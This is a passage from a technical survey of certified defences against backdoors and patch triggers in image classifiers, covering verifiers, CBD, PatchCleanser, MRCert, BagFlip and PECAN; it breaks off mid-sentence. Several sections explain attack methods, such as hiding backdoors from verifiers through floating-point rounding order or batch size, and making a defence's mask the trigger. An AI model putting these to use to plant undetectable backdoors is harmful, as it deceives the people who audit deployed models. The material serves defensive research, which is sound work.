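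Later research has tried to make such proofs more precise. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) treats shared perturbations as a relational property, one that links several runs of the same network. The verifier RABBit, described in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), splits the problem at a chosen ReLU into one case where the neuron's input is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. Pham and Sun mention such splitting as an option for their own method. It could turn some UNKNOWN results into proofs, but each split adds more cases to check. Fukuda and colleagues say that relational verification remains much less explored than per-image verification.

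A defender willing to retrain can also aim for a network that is easier to verify. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) trains networks to reduce an upper bound on the loss that one shared perturbation can cause, because computing the exact worst-case loss would take too long.

### Why finding triggers is harder than checking images

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network has a patch trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the patch has a fixed location and each of its pixels takes one of finitely many values, such as 256 grey levels. A trigger here is a patch that makes the network output the target class on every input from a given set.

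Confirming a trigger is harder than confirming that one image is vulnerable to a patch. For the image, a single successful patch is proof, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Problems whose "no" answers have such short proofs, such as whether an image resists every patch, belong to the class co-NP. But a defender who is given the right trigger patch still has to confirm that it works on every allowed input, which is itself a co-NP problem. Questions of the form "is there a patch such that, for every input, ..." belong to Σ₂ᵖ, one level higher. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in that class.

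The proof turns logical formulas into networks. One example uses the two conditions "u or v" and "u or not v", where u is the patch pixel, v is another pixel, and white means true and black means false. Wurm's network counts how many conditions hold and uses the count as the score of the ordinary class. The target class always scores 1.5. If the patch pixel is white, both conditions hold and the ordinary class wins by 2 to 1.5. If it is black, exactly one condition holds whatever v is, so the target class always wins by 1.5 to 1 and the black pixel is a trigger.

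With m conditions, the target class scores m − ½, so a patch is a trigger exactly when it prevents the rest of the image from satisfying all the conditions. Deciding whether some choice of the first variables does this is a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, and a fast, exact method for finding triggers would solve it too. Wurm also shows that allowing grey pixels in the rest of the image does not satisfy more conditions than using only black and white ones.

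It follows that no method can always decide the question using a number of calls to a per-image verifier that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same. Unlike known constructions of undetectable backdoors, this result does not depend on cryptographic assumptions. However, it concerns the hardest cases, and it does not rule out methods that are fast on most trained networks or methods that sometimes return UNKNOWN.

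Wurm describes Pham and Sun's problem as essentially the same, but Pham and Sun measure success on a finite test set. Given a candidate patch, a defender can quickly stamp it on all 10,000 test images and count the successes. Proving that no patch reaches θ on a given test set is therefore a co-NP problem, like per-image robustness. Wurm's problem is harder because the trigger must work on every input in a continuous set, which may include images that no camera would produce. A real backdoor that fails on random noise might not count as a trigger under that definition.

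Wurm also explains why the patch's pixels must come from a finite list. The condition "u or not u" holds whether u is true or false, so neither a black nor a white pixel is a trigger. But in Wurm's network, a pixel at exactly half brightness counts as neither true nor false, so the condition fails and the network predicts the target class. A search over continuous values would report a trigger that no black or white pixel can reproduce. His hardness proof therefore does not extend to continuous patches, and whether that version of the problem is equally hard is an open question.

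Wurm suggests that this could explain why gradient-based methods such as Neural Cleanse sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. His example is a network built to show the effect, and he gives no evidence that it is common in trained networks. Natural trojans are a better-documented explanation. A defender can check for the effect by rounding the reconstructed pixels and testing the patch again. If a proof shows that no patch with continuous pixel values works, then no patch with 256 grey levels works either, so Pham and Sun's SAFE results also cover the patches an attacker could use.

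### What the certificates assume

Pham and Sun's largest network in the repeated test had only 250 hidden neurons, and checking each target class took hours. The computation DeepPoly needs grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the widest layer. It also grows with the number of possible patch positions, which for a 3×3 patch rises from 676 on a digit image to 49,284 on a 224×224 photograph.

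Per-image verifiers can handle larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks named after VGG-16, a large image classifier, and vision transformers, but describes neural network verification as an open problem. A defender could use such tools to count the images that resist patches, but this would fail on networks where many images are vulnerable, but to different patches.

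The defender must also choose the patch's size and shape in advance. For a trigger with an irregular outline, Pham and Sun suggest verifying a square large enough to cover it. This is correct only if the extra pixels are the same on every image, like the black corners of many digit images, because the square overwrites those pixels with fixed values while the real trigger leaves them unchanged. Treating them as separate unknowns for each image would solve the problem but make the proof harder.

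The same method also handles some other triggers. If a trigger works on only one source class, the defender can run the procedure on images of that class alone. A blended trigger of known strength requires only a change to the input constraints, because blending is linear. Reflections are much harder to describe with such constraints, and the method does not cover input-specific triggers in general.

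Finally, the success rate applies only to the set of images the defender samples from. If a road-sign network passes the test on daylight photographs, a patch's success rate might still exceed θ on night photographs.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

All these proofs assume the network calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every intermediate result, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

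Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used this effect to hide a backdoor. They added a few neurons to a digit classifier, including one whose output depends on the order in which such a sum is added up. If the top left pixel was brighter than 5% of the maximum, the deployed network raised its predicted digit by one. They then checked the network with MIPVerify, which in theory always finds the right answer. Small changes could cause errors on 100% of test images, but MIPVerify gave a figure of 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

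The simplest version of this attack uses weights as large as 10¹⁷, which an inspector would notice, but these can be spread over 20 or 50 layers as products of ordinary-looking weights. One defence is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This did not affect accuracy on clean images, and it permanently switched off the backdoor in about half of cases. In a network where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify then detected the problem on 98.3% of test images.

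Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, made the computing environment the trigger. One of their networks classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a single graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. All ten verifier configurations they tested detected the network that depended on batch size, but missed a network that depended on numerical precision and a harder variant that depended on the order of addition. That variant did not misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried.

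Neither team tested certificates against patch triggers. But Pham and Sun's procedure relies on DeepPoly, one of the verifiers that failed in 2025, and on Gurobi, one of the solvers that failed in 2021. An attacker who supplies the finished model could use either team's method, but one who can only add a few poisoned training images would find it much harder to produce such finely balanced sums.

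The verification competition has also had to deal with rounding. It used to accept counterexamples that met the stated conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues note that borderline cases may still give different results in other environments.

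Szász and colleagues expect that reliable verifiers for deployed networks will have to make strong assumptions about the environment. If the order of operations is fixed and known, a verifier can follow the same order and apply the same rounding, so its bounds hold for the numbers the network actually computes. A company that relies on such a proof would have to repeat it after any change of hardware, software or batch size that alters the order or the rounding.

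## Can a detector guarantee that it will catch a backdoor?

A detection guarantee has to specify which attacks it covers, because no detector can catch them all. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues proved this in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) for attackers who replace part of the training data. They assume that poisoned data may overlap slightly with clean data. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss, even if it has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. If the data can take only finitely many values, a detector can reliably catch every attack only if the training set is large enough, which for 28×28 greyscale images means more than 10⁹⁰⁰ images.

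*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduced a certified backdoor detector for a restricted set of attacks. It guarantees an alarm if the trigger changes images only slightly and keeps working when random noise is added. CBD needs only predicted classes from the suspect network, so it can handle much larger networks than Pham and Sun's proofs. The defender must also have a clean set and know the network's architecture. CBD still applies when the attacker controls training, whereas earlier certified defences required the defender to control it.

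### Measuring the response to noise

CBD takes one image x_k from each of the K classes, choosing images that the network classifies correctly. It makes 1,024 noisy copies of each by adding independent random values to all the pixels, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The share of copies that the network assigns to class i estimates

p_i(x_k) = P(f(x_k + noise) = i).

CBD averages these shares over the K images and takes the largest average. The result is the local dominant probability, or LDP:

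s = max over i of (1/K) · Σ_k p_i(x_k).

Suppose a clean digit network assigns 82% of each image's noisy copies to the correct digit and 2% to each of the other nine. Every class then averages 10%, so the LDP is 0.10, the lowest possible value for ten classes. Now suppose a backdoored network assigns 90% of the noisy 7s and 40% of the noisy copies of every other digit to class 7. The average for class 7 is (9 × 0.40 + 0.90)/10 = 0.45, which is the LDP.

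A small trigger can cause such a rise because the triggered image lies close to the original. If the network still outputs class 7 when noise is added to the triggered image, a whole region around that image must belong to class 7. Adding noise to the original image will often produce an image in the same region.

In practice, clean networks have an LDP above the ideal value of 1/K. In one test on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in ten classes, their LDP averaged about 0.44, compared with an ideal of 0.1. The defender therefore needs to know what LDP is normal for clean networks on the task.

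### Setting the threshold

To find out, the defender trains N shadow models (Xiang and colleagues usually trained 100) on the clean set, using the suspect network's architecture, and computes the LDP of each. CBD then compares the suspect network's LDP with theirs using conformal prediction, which evaluates a new score by its rank among scores from known cases. If the new score comes from the same distribution as the known ones, it is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the distribution looks like.

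Shadow models have little training data, so a few may have an extremely high LDP. CBD can treat the m highest values as outliers, and β = m/N is their share. If c shadow models have a lower LDP than the suspect network, the p-value is

q = 1 − (1 + min(c, N − m)) / (N − m + 1).

CBD raises an alarm if q is at most α, usually 0.05. With 100 shadow models and no outliers, the suspect network's LDP must exceed at least 95 of theirs. With β at 0.2, it must exceed only 76. Raising β catches more backdoors but also makes false alarms more likely.

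### When an alarm is certain

Let τ be the shadow-model LDP that the suspect network must exceed to set off the alarm. Theorem 4.1 guarantees detection of a trigger with target class t if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − τ) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

- Δ is the size of the largest change the trigger makes to any of the K images. Size here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.
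- π measures the trigger's robustness. For each of the K images, CBD adds noise to the triggered version and records the share of copies that the network assigns to t. π is the lowest of these shares.
- Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(2.05) is about 0.98, so Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05.

The proof compares two overlapping clouds of noisy images, one centred on the original and one on the triggered image. At least a fraction π of the second cloud belongs to class t. In the worst case, these images all lie on the side furthest from the original. Even then, the share of the first cloud that belongs to t is at least

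Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ).

This holds for all K images, so the LDP must be at least as high. If it exceeds τ, CBD raises an alarm.

When σ = 1, π = 0.98 and τ = 0.6, the right-hand side of the theorem is −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.80, so the guarantee covers triggers with a norm below 1.80. For a faint trigger with a norm of 0.75, the LDP is at least Φ(1.30), or 0.90. The white square of the running example has a norm of 3 on a black background, because it changes nine pixels by 1 each. For that trigger, the proof guarantees an LDP of only Φ(−0.95), or 0.17, far below the threshold.

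### The limit on false alarms

A detector that always raises an alarm would catch every backdoor, so a detection guarantee is useful only with a limit on false alarms. Theorem 4.2 provides one. Let l be α(N − m + 1) rounded down. The false-alarm rate depends on which shadow models the defender happens to train, and it tends to be no higher than a random variable with the distribution

Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l).

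With 100 shadow models and α at 0.05, this variable averages 5.9% if the defender removes no outliers, and it stays below about 10% with 95% probability. With β at 0.2, the average is 24.8% and the 95% limit is about 32%. In the earlier example of a company that screens 995 clean models, a rate of 24.8% would mean about 247 false alarms. The strictest rule, which requires the suspect's LDP to exceed those of all 100 shadow models, gives an average of 1%. Lowering the average to 0.5% would take about 200 shadow models. A stricter threshold also shrinks the set of triggers that CBD is certain to catch.

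The limit assumes that shadow models are at least as likely as a properly trained clean network to exceed any given LDP. Xiang and colleagues argue that this generally holds because shadow models learn from less data, and their measurements on four datasets support the claim. But a defender can check the assumption for a new task only with properly trained clean networks, which would make the suspect network unnecessary.

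### Faint patterns and patches

The main test used random patterns with a norm of at most 0.75. A pattern at that limit, spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, changes each value by about 3.5 on the 0–255 scale. Xiang and colleagues trained 50 backdoored networks per dataset, all with an attack success rate of at least 90%. An attack counts as certified if it satisfies the inequality in Theorem 4.1.

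| Dataset | Detected | Certified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These are the best results over a range of values for σ and β, so a defender who must choose them in advance may do worse. For patterns with norms between 0.75 and 1.5, the best certified rates were 68%, 76%, 100% and 28%.

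A second test used more familiar triggers, with 20 networks for each combination of trigger and dataset. This time, Xiang and colleagues chose σ from the shadow models alone by increasing it until those models rarely classified noisy images correctly. The table gives detection rates at β = 0.2, with certified rates in brackets.

| Trigger | GTSRB | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |
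| Faint chessboard | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Blended noise | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |

CBD raised no false alarms on GTSRB or SVHN, but it flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 networks. Without outlier removal it flagged none, but the certified rates for patches fell to 5%, 45% and 5%. K-Arm detected every patch-backdoored network with 5% false alarms, although the researchers had set its threshold using networks they already knew to be clean or backdoored. Neural Cleanse detected 35% to 80% of the patch-backdoored networks with 20% to 40% false alarms.

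Few patches qualify for the guarantee because a patch changes a few pixels by a lot. A 3×3 patch that turns black into white in three colour channels changes 27 values by 1 each, so its norm is √27, or about 5.2. The chessboard on SVHN and CIFAR-10 covers the whole image but changes each value by at most 3/255, so its norm is at most 0.65. The test patches were random noise, 3×3 pixels on SVHN and 2×2 on the other two datasets, so their norms were below the maximums for those sizes, 5.2 and 3.5. Most were still too large for the guarantee, but CBD detected many of them anyway because networks seldom reach the worst case in the proof.

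Even the certified rates for patches may be too high. Xiang and colleagues estimate π as the share of the 1,024 noisy copies that reach the target class, without allowing for sampling error. If every copy of every image reaches it, the estimate is 1, Φ⁻¹(1 − π) is minus infinity, and a trigger of any size counts as certified. But 1,024 successes out of 1,024 show only that the true share is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. At that share, a threshold of 0.5 would limit the guarantee on SVHN, where σ was 0.39, to triggers with norms below about 1.1. A 3×3 patch of random colours typically makes a change of norm 1.5, even on a mid-grey background. The 65% certified rate on SVHN therefore probably depends on estimates of exactly 1.

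### What a silent detector rules out

The defender does not know Δ or π, because both depend on a trigger that may not exist. If CBD raises no alarm, the defender can conclude only that the network has no trigger for which the inequality holds. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.6, this rules out triggers with 98% robustness and a norm below 1.80. At 70% robustness, it rules out only triggers with a norm below 0.27, so a larger trigger, such as a white square, could still be present.

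The defender can learn somewhat more from the suspect network's own LDP. If it is 0.2, the network cannot contain a trigger that would have forced the LDP above 0.2, whatever the alarm threshold. Repeating the calculation with 0.2 instead of 0.6 rules out triggers with 98% robustness and a norm below 2.9, which is nearly enough to rule out the white square.

The guarantee also requires the trigger to work on all K images. A trigger that turns only 1s into 7s fails on most of them, so π is close to zero. Even a trigger with a 90% success rate has only a 39% chance of working on all of nine random digits. Pham and Sun's repeated test allows for such failures, and it covers 3×3 patches however much they change the pixels, but only on very small networks.

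Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or target classes. The proof of Theorem 4.1 would still apply to each trigger separately. But with two target classes, each noisy copy can be classified into only one of them, so an attacker may be able to keep both triggers below the robustness that the guarantee requires.

### Triggers that noise destroys

CBD does not detect the warping attack WaNet, because noise easily disrupts the attack's subtle, image-dependent changes. Xiang and colleagues suggest countering such triggers after deployment by classifying 1,024 noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote. On 20 WaNet networks for GTSRB and 20 for SVHN, a little noise sharply reduced the attack success rate with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

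They hope that certified detection and certified training will eventually cover all attacks together, with detection catching the stronger backdoors and training disabling the weaker ones. Adding noise at test time does not cover the remaining patch attacks, because a patch can be too large for CBD's guarantee and still work despite the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) also argues that taking a vote over noisy copies of an input is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. The vote works only if the network is right about most points near the input, and an attacker who controls the network can make it wrong about those points too.

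### Later guarantees

Later detectors with formal guarantees examine data instead of finished models. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for poisoned images in a training set. It trains a preliminary network on the set, adds noise to each image and measures the average change in the network's class probabilities. A small change suggests a trigger, because triggers tend to keep working when noise is added.

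Lin and colleagues state that RPP is guaranteed to detect triggers whose norm is above a threshold, whereas CBD's guarantee requires the norm to be below one. Their proof does not establish this, because it gives an upper limit on how often the network assigns noisy triggered images to the target class, and guaranteed detection needs a lower limit. A large trigger that stops working under noise can meet all the theorem's conditions and still cause a big change in the probabilities, so RPP would not flag it.

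RPP's limit on false alarms is sounder. With 100 clean calibration images and α set to 0.05, the limit is 6%, and the measured false-alarm rate stayed below that on clean images held back from training. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, however, RPP flagged 5.9% to 29.6% of clean images. The network had presumably trained on those images, so its predictions for them may have been unusually stable. That would violate the assumption that the test images resemble the calibration images.

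*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses conformal prediction to limit the share of poisoned image–text pairs that a detector misses. The method needs a reference set of pairs that behave like the attacker's, so an earlier stage must already have found representative poisoned examples. *IDEA* uses a conformal threshold to limit false alarms on clean screenshots, but this does not limit how many triggered screenshots it misses.

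## Can individual predictions be guaranteed against patch triggers?

A defender who cannot prove a whole network free of patch triggers may still be able to protect its individual predictions. The network keeps its backdoor, but the system around it gives the right answer on a particular image whatever patch the attacker adds. If the network is already trained, the defender can do this by covering parts of the image. A defender who controls training can also limit the damage from poisoned examples.

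### Masks that cover every position

The main method for networks that are already trained is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). (This is a different Xiang from the one behind CBD.) It covers the image with one mask after another, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. Unlike methods that search an input for a suspicious region, it does not locate the patch.

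The defender picks the largest patch to defend against, p pixels wide, and the number of masks k along each side of an image n pixels wide. The step s between masks and the mask width m are then

s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1.

For a 3×3 patch on a 28×28 digit with six masks per side, the stride s is 5 and the mask width m is 7. The masks start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 21, and at the same row numbers. A mask that starts at column 5 covers columns 5 to 11, so it hides the full width of any patch that starts between columns 5 and 9. The next mask starts at column 10 and hides patches that start from there. Each of the 676 possible patch positions is completely hidden by at least one of the 36 masks.

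PatchCleanser then classifies the image as follows:

1. It runs the network on the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, it returns that class.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If all 36 predictions match the one under the first mask alone, it returns that class.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common class from step 1.

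The backdoored network classifies the stamped 3 as a 7, and only the mask in the bottom right corner hides the whole white square. Suppose the network predicts 3 under this mask and 7 under the other 35. PatchCleanser then keeps the corner mask in place and adds each second mask in turn. The square is already hidden, so the second mask can only hide part of an ordinary 3. If the network predicts 3 every time, PatchCleanser returns 3.

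### Why no patch can change the answer

To certify a PatchCleanser prediction, the defender takes a clean image with a known label and runs the network on it with each mask alone and with each pair of masks. With 36 masks, this makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 masked versions. If the network classifies all of them correctly, no patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser misclassify that image.

The proof uses one simple fact. A mask that hides the patch leaves exactly the same pixels as it would on the clean image. A wrong answer would have to come from one of the three steps:

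- **Step 1** cannot return a wrong class, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct one, so the predictions cannot all agree on a wrong class.
- **Step 2** cannot return one either. Whatever the first mask is, one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct class, which breaks the agreement.
- **Step 3** would return a wrong class only if the correct class were in the minority. But then the mask that hides the patch would have passed the test in step 2, and PatchCleanser would already have returned the correct class.

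Xiang and colleagues studied attacks at test time, but their theorem also holds for backdoored networks because the proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained. The proof requires correct predictions on masked clean images, but when part of the patch is visible, the network can give any output, including one an attacker has trained it to give. The theorem also covers natural trojans and patches that the attacker designs separately for each image.

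The defender gets the certificate by running the real network, so the result does not depend on approximations of its neurons or on exact arithmetic. However, the certificate holds only if the network behaves the same way during the check and in deployment. A network whose output depends on batch size, like the one Szász and colleagues built, could pass a check run in large batches and then fail on single images.

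The check needs the correct label, so it cannot certify new images. The defender instead measures certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that pass. If 62% pass, no patch can cause errors on more than 38% of those images, and the limit should be about the same for similar new images.

### When the mask itself is the trigger

A mask is a patch with fixed pixels, so an attacker who expects black masks can make a black square the trigger, and the defence can then activate the backdoor on a clean image. Suppose a road-sign network predicts "speed limit" whenever a black square covers one particular mask position. On a clean stop sign, the network predicts "stop" under 35 of PatchCleanser's masks and "speed limit" under the other one. PatchCleanser then adds second masks to the image that gave "speed limit", but the black square is still there, so all 36 predictions are "speed limit"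 and PatchCleanser returns that class.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the stop sign fails the check on masked versions and so gets no certificate. The defender would also notice that PatchCleanser misclassifies most of the clean set, unless the trigger works only on a kind of image that the clean set lacks.

Xiang and colleagues suggest coloured masks for tasks in which an ordinary mask could change an image's meaning. They should help here too. The proof works with any fixed colour or pattern, so the defender can choose one at random after receiving the network, when the attacker can no longer train for it.

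### Accuracy and running time

The table gives results for a vision transformer, which without any defence classified 84.8% of ImageNet images and 99.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

| Images | Patch, share of image | Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 99.0% | 94.3% |
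| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

On ImageNet, the best earlier defence achieved 26.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of only 54.6%. It required a network whose features each depend on a small region of the image, which limits how many features a patch can affect but also makes the network less accurate.

The certificate fails if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed. Assuming a larger patch lowers clean accuracy only slightly but reduces the number of predictions that can be certified. For a patch covering a quarter of an ImageNet image, certified accuracy was 20.5%.

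Defending against other patch shapes requires more masks. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% for any rectangle of at most that area. For two square patches of 1% each, the defender has to check combinations of four masks, and certified accuracy was 45.8%.

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the network at least 36 times per image, and up to 666 times if many of the predictions on masked images disagree. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 17 for the network alone. Using only four larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but reduced certified accuracy to about 44%. An attacker can slow the system down by submitting images with patches that make the masked predictions disagree, even if the final answer is correct.

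A variant called challenger masking reduces the worst-case number of model runs from growing with the square of the number of masks to growing in proportion to it. It takes two masks that give different classes, applies both together, and discards the mask whose class differs from the combined result. On a certified image, a mask that hides the patch is never discarded, because adding a second mask still gives the correct class. Certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

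### Networks that cannot cope with masks

The theorem holds however the network was trained, but few of a network's predictions can be certified if it cannot recognise partly covered objects. Xiang and colleagues trained the networks in their main tests on images with parts covered at random. Without this training, a ResNet's certified accuracy fell from 78.8% to 39.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.3% to 0.9% on photographs of house numbers.

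Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found the same problem with German road signs. They allowed for a patch covering 2.4% of the image, and the masks were large enough to hide the symbol in the middle of a sign. For a small network with ordinary training, the error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border and 50% to 59% with a mask over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

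To remedy this, they train on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with more of the masks near the centre. The table shows the effect on 2,000 test images. For the last two columns, they added a patch optimised against the undefended network to each image.

| Network | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with a patch, undefended | Accuracy with a patch, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
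| Small network | Ordinary | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network | With masks | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

PatchCleanser did more harm than good on networks with ordinary training. A company that buys a finished road-sign classifier may therefore get almost no protection from PatchCleanser without retraining the network. The company does not have to remove a backdoor first, because it can check the certificates after retraining. But Saxena and colleagues trained on 26,640 labelled images, far more than most defenders have in a clean set.

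### Images that may already carry a patch

In service, an image arrives without a label and may already contain a trigger. The defender can check whether the predictions under all pairs of masks match the prediction without a mask. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that an otherwise certifiable image always fails this check if a patch has changed the network's prediction. The mask that hides the patch restores the original class, which differs from the unmasked prediction. PatchCleanser still returns the correct answer on such an image, but it gives the user no way to confirm that the answer is safe.

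MRCert can guarantee individual predictions against patch triggers by using up to four masks at once. If the two-mask check fails, MRCert looks for a first mask under which the prediction stays the same whichever three masks it adds. The first mask removes the patch already in the image. A second covers any further patch an attacker might add, and the last two confirm that the prediction is stable. The certificate guarantees that MRCert would have made the same prediction on the clean original, provided the image carries at most one patch of the assumed size.

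Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches covering 0.5% of the image. MRCert gave a correct, certified answer on 35.1% of the images where the patch had fooled the undefended network, and on 24.8% when the patches covered 2%. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of these images in either test. On clean images, however, PatchCURE had higher certified accuracy than MRCert, with 63.5% against 57.8% for the smaller patch and 53.4% against 39.5% for the larger. MRCert took 34 hours to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one graphics processor, about 2.4 seconds each.

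MRCert does not use the true label, so it can certify a wrong answer. On the road-sign network with the black-square trigger, a clean stop sign under the trigger mask would be classified as "speed limit". No further mask would change that prediction, so MRCert would certify it. A defender should therefore measure MRCert's accuracy on labelled clean images before relying on its certificates.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks to reduce computation. It reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser.

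That figure is not comparable to PatchCleanser's. CertMask arranges its masks so that six of them hide any patch. If the predictions disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the most common class if no class does. The theorems in the main paper prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that this rule gives the right answer. A backdoored network could predict the correct class under the six masks that hide the patch and one other, "speed limit" under exactly six more, and a third class under the rest. CertMask would then return "speed limit", because the correct class would appear seven times instead of six.

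The time saving is also doubtful. The paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks with the settings for a 2% patch, more than the 666 runs PatchCleanser needs in the worst case.

### Adding noise to the training data

The remaining guarantees are for a defender who trains the network on data that an attacker may have poisoned. They assume limits on both the trigger and the amount of poisoning. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues argue that the field needs methods with such guarantees, because attackers can adapt to defences based on rules of thumb. Their short discussion of certified repair includes only one example, randomised smoothing, and no test results.

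Randomised smoothing against backdoors treats training and prediction as a single procedure. The defender adds random noise to the training data and to the incoming image, trains a network and records its prediction. The defender repeats this, usually about 1,000 times, and returns the most common class. A small change to the data or the image only slightly changes how likely each noisy version is, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

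A simplified example shows how to calculate the worst case. Suppose the noisy versions of the data and image fall into three groups:

| Group | Probability without attack | Probability with attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

Without an attack, 95% of the networks predict a 3. In the worst case, the other 5% all belong to group C, the group that the attack makes more likely. Then all of groups A and B and half of group C predict a 3. Under attack, these networks have a total probability of 10% + 50% + 20% = 80%, so the majority prediction is still a 3.

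Two early methods of this kind appeared in 2020. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, assumes a limit on the total size of the changes to the pixels. The second, which later papers call FeatFlip, is by a different Wang and colleagues and assumes a limit on the number of changed pixels or labels. Both methods have to add noise to the whole training set, which makes their guarantees weak.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) reduces this problem by training each network on a small random sample, or bag. If an attacker poisons 1% of the training data, a bag of 100 images contains no poisoned image with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and rarely contains more than a few. BagFlip also changes each pixel at random with a fixed probability, such as 20%, in both the bag and the incoming image.

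The table compares the methods on two-class tasks. The attacker may change one pixel in the incoming image and one pixel in each poisoned training image. In the test on 1s and 7s, he may change the label of a poisoned training image instead of a pixel.

| Task | Method | Accuracy without certificates | Certified, no poisoning | Certified, with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | FeatFlip | 98% | 36% | 0% (0.5% poisoned) |
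| Digits 1 and 7 | BagFlip | 97% | 81% | 60% (0.5% poisoned) |
| Digits 0 and 1 | RAB | 100% | 74.4% | 0% (1.5% poisoned) |
| Digits 0 and 1 | BagFlip | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.5% (1.5% poisoned) |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | RAB | 73.3% | 0% | 0% (0.1% poisoned) |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | BagFlip | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% (0.1% poisoned) |

BagFlip is clearly better than the earlier methods, but its one-pixel limit is far below the nine pixels of the white square. These limits do not cover even the simplest BadNets attack, which changes one pixel and the label. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, BagFlip could certify almost nothing against backdoors.

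Training the 1,000 networks for MNIST took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. The guarantee also has a small probability of error that grows as the defender reuses the networks, so the defender must retrain them after a fixed number of predictions.

### Dividing the training data

The same researchers later avoided random noise in *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023). The defender uses a fixed rule to divide the training data into separate parts and trains one network on each, so a poisoned example that the attacker adds can affect only one network. For each incoming image, the defender also tries to certify, for each network, that no trigger in the chosen family can change its prediction. Networks that fail this check abstain.

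Suppose there are 100 networks and the image shows a 3. Of these, 70 predict a 3 and pass the check, 20 predict a 7 and pass it, and 10 fail it. In the worst case, a trigger makes all 10 uncertified networks predict a 7, so the vote is 70 to 30. Each poisoned example can then move one more network from 3 to 7, which reduces the lead of 40 votes by two. With r poisoned examples, the 3 still wins if

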